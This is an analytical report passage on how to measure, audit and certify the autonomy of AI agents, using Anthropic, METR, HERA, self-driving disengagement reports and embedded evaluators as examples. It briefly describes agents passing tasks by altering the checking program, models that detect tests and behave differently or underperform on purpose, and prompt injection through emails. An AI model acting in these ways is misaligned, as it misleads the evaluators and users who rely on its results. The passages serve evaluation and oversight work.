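Anthropic contrasted its 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent spent working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the same piece of work could count as five hours on METR's scale and 40 minutes on Anthropic's. The gap between the two figures therefore does not by itself show unused autonomy.

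Another difference is that METR's figure depends on how often the agent succeeds, while a turn counts towards Anthropic's whether or not the work was good. METR's agents also had no users to consult, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions, which ends the turn.

Anthropic explains most of this, and says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics. But in the main text it concludes that together they suggest models get less freedom than they could handle. That may be true, and the smooth growth in turn length is some evidence for it, but the gap between 42 minutes and five hours is not. A fair comparison would have the agent do the same tasks twice, once alone and once with ordinary users, and record success and interventions each time.

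### Counting interventions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that consider both an agent's success and the human help it receives. The paper studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in something it will read, such as an email. The agent in the study tracks which information came from untrusted sources and must ask a person before taking a consequential action that such information may have influenced.

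*Task completion rate at k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than *k* interventions. It counts only the tasks completed alone when *k* is zero, and becomes an ordinary completion rate, which measures capability, when *k* has no limit. *Human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completed.

No people took part in the experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would approve them. They left out failed tasks because a real user would probably refuse some requests and give up. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing two designs on the same tasks, but a company that used the measure in advertising could leave out the cases in which its staff struggled most.

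A lower load can also mean that each intervention covers more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out ten items listed in an email. The agent could ask for approval ten times, or ask once whether the user trusts the email, which cuts the load from ten to one. Kolluri and colleagues gave their agent this second option, which helped reduce the load by up to 1.9 times compared with an earlier design. The agent does work more independently after the single approval, but that approval matters more, because a user who vouches for a malicious email lets all ten actions through.

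#### One log and several advertisements

This invented log of 100 tasks shows how the two measures work:

| Outcome | Tasks | Interventions on each | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed alone | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed with a little help | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Completed with more help | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Failed | 10 | Not counted | Not counted |

The completion rate is 60% with no interventions allowed, 85% with one and 90% with three. The load is 25 + 15, or 40. A marketing department could describe the same month in several ways:

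| Advertisement | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Completes 90% of tasks" | 90 ÷ 100 | A person helped with 30 of them |
| "Two-thirds of completed work needs no human" | 60 ÷ 90 | The 10 failures |
| "Only 0.4 interventions per task" | 40 ÷ 100 | Any help on the failed tasks |
| "99.2% of actions need no human" | 1 − (40 ÷ 5,000), at 50 actions per task | Two in five tasks failed or needed help |

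All four calculations are correct. The 60% is the most informative single figure because it is the share of all tasks that the agent finished without help. But it would be unfair to publish only that figure, because the agent finished another 25 tasks with one intervention each, and many customers would pay for that.

If staff stepped in six times on each failed task before giving up, counting those 60 missing interventions would raise the rate from 0.4 to 1 per task. A developer could also lower its measured intervention load by making the agent give up sooner, since help on abandoned tasks doesn't count.

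#### Repairs after the log closes

Now suppose that staff look at the results a week later. They have to repair 20 of the 60 tasks that the agent completed alone and 10 of the 25 that it completed with one intervention. An evaluator could count each repair as one more intervention, or decide that work in need of repair was never complete:

| Measure | Log as it closed | Repairs count as interventions | Repaired tasks count as failures |
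|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with no interventions | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Completed with at most one | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| Completed with at most three | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Human-in-the-loop load | 40 | 70 | 30 |

Both corrections reduce the share of work done alone to 40%, but they move the load in opposite directions. The load falls to 30 in the last column because that column excludes ten repaired tasks and the interventions on them. Anyone who saw only the load would think the agent had become more autonomous. Reports should therefore give the load together with the completion rate, and state the time at which the task ends for both. If staff also finish the ten failed tasks by hand, customers receive 100 finished tasks and cannot tell which ones the agent did.

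#### Interventions per decision

Measuring autonomy per task gives a one-line correction the same weight as a year-long project. Measuring it per decision avoids this but requires defining what counts as a decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

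Reporting those two percentages separately was wise, because a combined figure would depend on how finely the model divided the work. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, a typical user would make 7 of the planning decisions and 2 of the execution decisions, or 45% of the total. If the model split the same coding work into 90 execution decisions, the user would make 7 planning decisions and 18 execution decisions, or 25% of the total, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

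Counting messages gives a different impression of an agent's autonomy. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. If the first prompt states the task, the user intervenes three times in 40 actions, or 0.075 times per action. Even at this low rate, the user may have chosen most of what the agent built.

### When the maker decides what counts

A count loses its value when the companies that report it also decide what to include, as in California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars. State rules define a disengagement as leaving autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately, but the company decides whether safety required the takeover.

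A self-driving car's disengagement rate depends on which driver takeovers the company counts. Suppose a company's cars cover 100,000 miles and its drivers take over 500 times. The engineers replay each case in a simulator, conclude that the car would have coped in 480 of them, and report the other 20. The published rate is then one disengagement every 5,000 miles instead of every 200. The engineers may be right, since cautious drivers often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. But another company with the same record might report all 500, and its cars would look 25 times worse. In 2018 Apple began reporting only what it called "important" disengagements, which made its later figures look far better than its earlier ones.

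News outlets used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, which rewarded companies for testing on quiet roads or telling their drivers to wait longer before taking over. The count also left out some of the most relevant human work. When a remote agent advises a car, the car stays in autonomous mode, so the help does not count as a disengagement. Robotaxi companies have kept secret how often this happens. Tesla avoided the count for 2020 by classing its tests as driver assistance.

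A regulator could fix part of this by requiring each company to report the total number of takeovers and the number it considers necessary, with the reason for each exclusion. The company would then have to defend its judgment in public. The total would still depend on where its cars drove, so the report would also need to describe the roads and the weather.

### An experiment that lists every intervention

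Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) come close to that standard in *HERA*. HERA is an AI agent that measures quantum devices in a physics laboratory. In the main trial, it had to work out how the carbon layers in two graphene devices were stacked. An expert had already measured both devices and sealed the answers, and neither HERA nor the operator supervising it had access to them. The researchers also committed in advance to publishing every session, so they couldn't publish only the good ones.

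They counted as an intervention "any message the operator sends after granting autonomy, however minor". The one exception was a message that the operator resent, with nothing new in it, because a provider outage had interrupted HERA. They then ran four more sessions on one of the devices, some without most of the laboratory's written guidance, and listed the interventions in all six:

| Session | Guidance | Before the conclusion | After it | Agreed with the expert? |
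|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1, Claude Fable 5 | Full | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Device 2, Claude Fable 5 | Full | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Device 2, Claude Fable 5 again | Full | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Device 2, Claude Opus 5 | Full | 0 | 2 | Yes, with less confidence |
| Device 2, Claude Fable 5 | Software tools only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Device 2, Claude Opus 5 | Software tools only | 1 | 2 | No |

Counting interventions separately before and after the system reaches its conclusion accounts for repairs made after the log closes. Opus 5 with full guidance reached its first answer without help. The operator then asked for a more detailed measurement, which raised Opus 5's confidence to match the expert's. From the table, a reader can count zero interventions for the first answer or two for the whole session.

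Descriptions of the interventions matter as much as their number, because a count alone gives a decisive intervention the same weight as a reminder to save a file. On the first device, HERA stopped because of a possible electrical fault and waited 11.4 hours overnight for the operator to confirm that it could continue. That was only one intervention, but the session would have ended without it. In a separate search for superconductivity, HERA concluded that a device did not superconduct. After one message pointing out that it hadn't searched the whole accessible range, it found the superconductor.

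This definition can still miss human involvement. The published table lists zero interventions for one session in the superconductivity search, but that session ran in a mode that required the operator to execute every measurement HERA wrote. A broader definition would count each execution as an approval. Gomez and colleagues list the mode next to the count, so readers can correct for it, whereas an advertisement would probably have included only the count.

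People also did considerable work before each session. The laboratory had written 29 measurement guides totalling about 45,000 words, and an expert spent a few hours preparing documents for the superconductivity search. The paper discloses this work but does not include it in the intervention count. The blinded trial covered only two devices, so its results are weak evidence of HERA's general reliability. The expert who supplied the sealed answers also graded the sessions and was an author of the paper. Anthropic, whose models HERA uses, supported the work through an award but had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers published the full transcripts, so others can count the interventions themselves.

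### Reading the code

An evaluator can also learn something about an agent without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code that connects a language model to its tools and its user. This costs little and avoids the risk of running a possibly dangerous agent. Their scheme rates five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. In a pilot, three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The last column shows how well they agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

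| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
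| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. They had the most trouble with actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in the framework's standard settings.

The human-in-the-loop rating depends largely on one setting, which tells an agent to ask for input always, never, or only when deciding whether to stop. Inspectors can find this setting quickly, but it may not describe the whole system, because an application can have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues also raise a question that can't be settled by checking the setting, which is whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools.

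Some of the scheme's five ratings measure risk more than autonomy. An agent that keeps no logs is harder to supervise, but it doesn't need less help than one that does. Access to the whole internet makes mistakes more serious without making the agent better at working alone. Regulators may well care about these risks, but they should be wary of treating the sum of the five ratings as a measure of autonomy.

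Code inspection shows what a developer has allowed an agent to do. It doesn't show how often the agent succeeds, whether users have changed the settings, or whether staff fix the results afterwards. An inspector who had read Presto's ordering software might not have learned that workers abroad were typing in the orders. The method is best at catching contradictions, such as when a company tells a regulator that a person approves every decision but the code contains no step that waits for a person.

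### Tests that score too low or too high

A test understates autonomy when it doesn't show everything the system can do, either because it was rushed or because the developer deliberately aimed for a low score. METR tries to prevent this by running each new model on a small set of practice tasks, where METR staff choose the surrounding software and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards they check whether the agent's text limit was high enough. Without these steps, a low score could mean only that the agent reached the limit halfway through a task.

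HERA shows how much the set-up of a test can affect a model's score. Gomez and colleagues asked six models to design the trial's central measurement, with and without the laboratory's written guidance. All six produced better designs on average with the guidance. A test without it would have underrated every model as a laboratory assistant, but scores from a test with it would be too high for a laboratory that has no written guidance. The Remote Labor Index's scores also rose partly because its testers improved the agents' set-up. An evaluator should therefore report the set-up with the score and ask whether the developer gives its customers the same set-up.

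Easy tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent completes 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones without help. On a test with 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, it scores 82%. That score is accurate for the test, but in a workplace where 70% of the tasks are hard, the agent would complete just under 50% without help.

Existing tests are unrepresentative in a similar way. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US labour market and found them concentrated on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks covered it. They suggest that developers favour work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Such work probably also needs fewer interventions, because the agent has less to ask about.

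An agent can also pass a task by exploiting the scoring, for instance by changing the program that checks its answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for possible cases in its results, and several people then review the suspicious ones.

A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to correct for. If a model detects that nobody will answer its questions, it may continue where it would have stopped to consult a real customer, and the test will record fewer interventions than ordinary use would. It may also take more care than usual. The error can go the other way if the model performs badly on purpose. Before each HERA trial session, the researchers searched the session's instructions for words such as "benchmark" and "ground truth" that might reveal a comparison with a known answer. This removes the obvious clues, but a model could still infer from an unusually tidy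 task that it is being tested.

A better check is to take some tasks that customers have already given an agent, rerun them under test conditions, and compare the success and intervention rates with those from live use. If the agent needs help on 5% of the tasks in the test and 30% of the same tasks in live use, the test has overstated its autonomy, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. To make this comparison, an evaluator needs the developer's live logs, including records of repairs staff made after delivery.

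## Who should measure and what access they need

A developer that agrees to share its logs can still choose which ones to share. Suppose ten customers each give an agent the same number of tasks, and it finishes 60% of them overall without human help. For the three customers with the best results, the figures are 75%, 80% and 85%. If the developer hands over only those three customers' logs, an honest evaluator who counts every intervention will report 80%. The evaluator's definition and arithmetic are sound, but the figure overstates the agent's autonomy across all ten customers. A developer can also inflate the figure by choosing easy test tasks, or by hiring an evaluator who won't ask about the other seven customers.

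### What public documents can establish

Outsiders with no special access can at least read what developers publish. Researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities did this for the 2025 AI Agent Index, which describes 30 agents as of the end of that year. Seven specialists filled in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as technical capabilities, user control and safety testing. A second person reviewed every entry.

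The Index rates autonomy from L1 to L5. These levels match the five user roles, from operator to observer, in the scale by Feng and colleagues. Feng worked on both. The Index rates agents that operate a web browser L4 or L5 because users have little chance to intervene once a task starts. It rates agents for businesses L1 or L2 while the customer is designing a workflow, and L3 to L5 once the workflow is running. A vendor could therefore honestly quote either a low or a high level for the same product.

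The researchers considered 13 of the 30 agents to have frontier levels of autonomy. Only four of those had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

These counts cover what developers disclosed, and some of the other nine may have tested their agents without publishing the results. The autonomy ratings have a more serious limit because the researchers relied mostly on the developers' own documents and demonstrations. They tried out some interfaces but ran no experiments. If contractors finished an agent's tasks but the developer's manual said it worked alone, careful readers would agree on a rating that was too high. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and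 just four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The Index is still useful for finding contradictions, because anyone can compare its entry for a product with the latest advertisement. To find out whether either is true, someone has to test the product.

### The Dutch review of Tesla's system

A government regulator can demand a test, but the manufacturer may still influence how the regulator carries it out. Reuters examined hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators for *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), published in Claims Journal. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, mattered most because EU rules required one country to approve Full Self-Driving first and then endorse it to the others. Regulators in other countries are relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide how to vote.

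According to Reuters, Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the testing. RDW's staff often replied in conciliatory language about "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on regulating autonomous vehicles read the exchanges for Reuters and had concerns about the agency's impartiality.

RDW said that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is routine. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Engineers at a regulator can't test a complicated car without asking its maker how it works, and polite emails don't prove that the regulator lowered its standards. Tesla's influence over the test methods is more worrying than the tone of the emails, because a regulator can judge the results impartially even when the manufacturer has made the test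 too easy.

Tesla also sent regulators across Europe its own safety research, which seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed for Reuters. They found several flaws:

- Tesla's professional engineering drivers drove the cars that used Full Self-Driving (FSD), while ordinary owners drove the cars in the comparison group.
- The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, compared with hundreds of millions for the others, which was too few to compare crash rates.
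- Tesla used substitutes for crashes, such as honking, hard braking and failing to signal. Hard braking can be a fair indicator of danger, but the researchers considered honking and signalling poor ones.
- Tesla had not sought outside review of its data or methods.

All seven said that the study gave no evidence for Tesla's central claim, that FSD prevents fatal crashes. As a rough calculation, if ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million miles, they would average 0.001 fatal crashes in 200,000 miles. Even a system ten times as dangerous would almost certainly finish the trial without one.

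These studies concern safety, but the comparison group would also distort a measure of autonomy. A trained driver may take over less often than a nervous owner because they know what the system can probably handle. They may also take over more often because their job is to find faults. RDW could have avoided this by choosing ordinary owners at random and collecting the takeover records directly from their cars.

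### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies usually let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the procedures around the model. Autonomy also depends on those procedures, and an evaluator who receives only the model can't see staff stepping in when it fails. The software around a model matters too, and can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

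Outside testers have also had little freedom to publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The excerpts also listed the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester might have been unable to explain the restrictions. OpenAI said it never made payment depend on the results.

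In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a closer arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

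| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR, six staff | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research, six staff for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
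| OpenAI: METR | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with records of its behaviour | OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI: Transluce, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

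Under OpenAI's general terms, the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

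In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and the work they will do, but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

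The restriction on Slack would matter a great deal to someone checking a claim of autonomy. At Nate, the shopping app, a Slack message contradicted the official automation rate. An evaluator who could interview only approved employees might never have learned of that message.

#### What the first embedded report could show

METR published its first report under the new terms on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though the company let them use its models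 for free.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than leaving the redactions undisclosed, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment.

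METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but people who had only that version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the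 company's early-warning threshold.

METR's willingness to publish that disagreement is good evidence of its independence, but its position is still fragile. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

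Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

The OpenAI assessments concern alignment and monitoring, and none was designed to measure how much human help customers' agents need. An evaluator measuring that could use the same kind of access, but would also need customer logs and staffing records.

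### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a more standardised check, in which an outside body issues a digital certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. This body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. The developer gives it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer then runs private tests and grants the certificate if the agent passes. If the agent fails, the developer has to revise the agent or the evidence.

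A certificate covers one version of an agent in one environment. A developer that gives the agent a new tool or moves it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard has to apply for renewal, although the issuer could handle minor changes quickly. Developers that update their agents every week might find even quick renewals burdensome.

Because the certificate sets a maximum, it mainly prevents understatement. A developer couldn't tell a regulator that its agent always consults the user if the issuer had watched it act alone. But an agent certified for L5, the highest level, might still need constant help. To catch overstatement, an issuer would need the second procedure Feng and colleagues describe, an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, it tries again with a person on standby who can only give approvals, and then with progressively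 more human help. Its level depends on how little help it needs to reach the required success rate. The issuer would also have to make sure the developer's own staff weren't helping remotely.

Feng and colleagues don't discuss what happens if developers can choose among issuers. If five issuers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a particular agent, and their errors are independent, a developer that applies to all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one undeserved certificate. If developers pay for the certificates, issuers also have a reason to become more lenient, since a strict issuer loses customers.

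A public register of every application, including failures and withdrawals, would expose a developer that applied repeatedly. It would be better still if a regulator assigned the issuer and paid it from a levy on the industry. Neither remedy works unless someone decides who is qualified to assess AI systems. The State of AI, in a commentary on AI testing, notes that nobody accredits assessors of AI capabilities, but argues that this is no reason to wait. The first firms to audit companies' data security had no accreditation either, and standards followed after buyers refused to take sellers' word.

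### Trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object that outside checks expose trade secrets, as several robotaxi companies did when Senator Markey asked how often people helped their cars. A detailed log shows where a system fails, which could help a rival, and sometimes how to make it fail, which could help an attacker. But this objection is much stronger for some records than for others.

An overall intervention rate reveals little about how a system works. Companies testing autonomous cars in California have had to report disengagements publicly for years, so it is hard to argue that any such figure must stay secret. A rate does reveal something about costs, so a developer might prefer to publish it once a year or as a range. Even a range as wide as "between 10% and 20% of trips" would be more informative than no figure.

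A developer can keep the log behind the rate confidential if an outsider has examined it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how an evaluator can protect what it sees. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, lets only the people evaluating a model see its output, and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". It also records its own slips and near misses. These measures can't rule out a leak, but companies already accept a similar risk when they show their accounts to financial auditors.

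Random sampling lets an evaluator check for hidden human help while the company keeps most of its records private. If people secretly helped with 5% of the tasks in a log, an evaluator who examined 60 tasks chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works only if the sampled records mention the help, so an evaluator should compare them with evidence that the company keeps for other reasons. Suppose a company's shopping app handles 10,000 orders a month, and the company claims that software completes 95% of them. If a person takes five minutes to complete an order, the other 500 would need about 42 hours of human work. Contractors' invoices for 800 hours that month would suggest that people were completing nearly all 10,000 orders.

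Some information will remain too sensitive to publish, and the evaluator should say whether withholding it was justified. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions on criteria that included their scope and the reasons given for them. A developer that advertises a system's autonomy should have to either publish the figure that supports the claim and the definition of an intervention, or stop making the claim.

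### How to check one claim

Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and the science of measuring that risk is young. Claims about autonomy are easier to verify, since an evaluator can count human actions without predicting what a future system might do. But the developer still has to make a claim specific enough to check.

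Take a company that advertises a coding agent as "95% autonomous". A minimum check would have eight steps:

1. **Wording.** The developer restates the claim so that it could be false. For example: "In March, version 4 completed 95% of the repairs that paying customers requested, with no intervention by anyone between the request and 14 days after release." The 14 days are there to include later corrections.
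2. **Evaluator.** A regulator, or another body that the developer doesn't control, assigns the evaluator. The evaluator holds no shares in the company, receives a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and discloses any job offers.
3. **Plan.** Before seeing the data, the evaluator publishes the definition of an intervention, the sample size and the reasons for which a task may be left out.
4. **Records.** The developer provides an index of all the month's tasks, including those that failed or that customers abandoned. The evaluator picks 400 at random and examines the full log of each, including any later repairs.
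5. **People.** The evaluator compares the logs with staff rosters and contractors' invoices, visits at least once without notice, and can speak privately to any employee who worked on the system.
6. **Rerun.** The evaluator repeats some of the tasks with the set-up that customers get and with the developer's staff unable to help. A large drop in the success rate would suggest that the logs had missed something.
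7. **Review.** The developer has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct errors and request redactions. It can't veto the report or extend the deadline.
8. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes the result whether or not it favours the developer, along with the definition, the version, the margin of error, the redactions and any access that the developer refused.

If 332 of the 400 tasks had no intervention, the result is 83%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the claim of 95% is wrong. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as having counted only help from customers, as Presto counted only help from restaurant staff. It could publish that figure too, if it said whose help it left out.

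Some of these steps are already in place. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Editorial control is newer and less secure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review under an older agreement. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers were free to disclose it.

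A full check would be too expensive to require for every small product. A start-up with a few customers could begin by checking a random sample of 60 tasks and its payroll, while a company that carries passengers or wants to avoid duties that a regulator imposes should go through all eight steps. The result should expire when the developer makes a major change to the system or after a year, whichever comes first. Military systems would need evaluators with security clearance, and the public might see only a summary.

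Finally, the law should require the developer to use the verified figure everywhere. If the evaluator finds 83%, the advertisement, the report to investors and the filing with the regulator should all give 83%, with the same definition and date. The developer could then no longer benefit from giving buyers and regulators different figures. It could still add other facts for each audience, such as the cost for customers or the security measures for a regulator.

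A developer might respond by dropping the number and simply calling its product "autonomous". So the duty to publish a verified figure should apply to anyone who uses that word, or an equivalent such as "self-driving", to sell a product. It should also apply to anyone who tells a regulator that a human makes the decisions, because that is a claim about autonomy.
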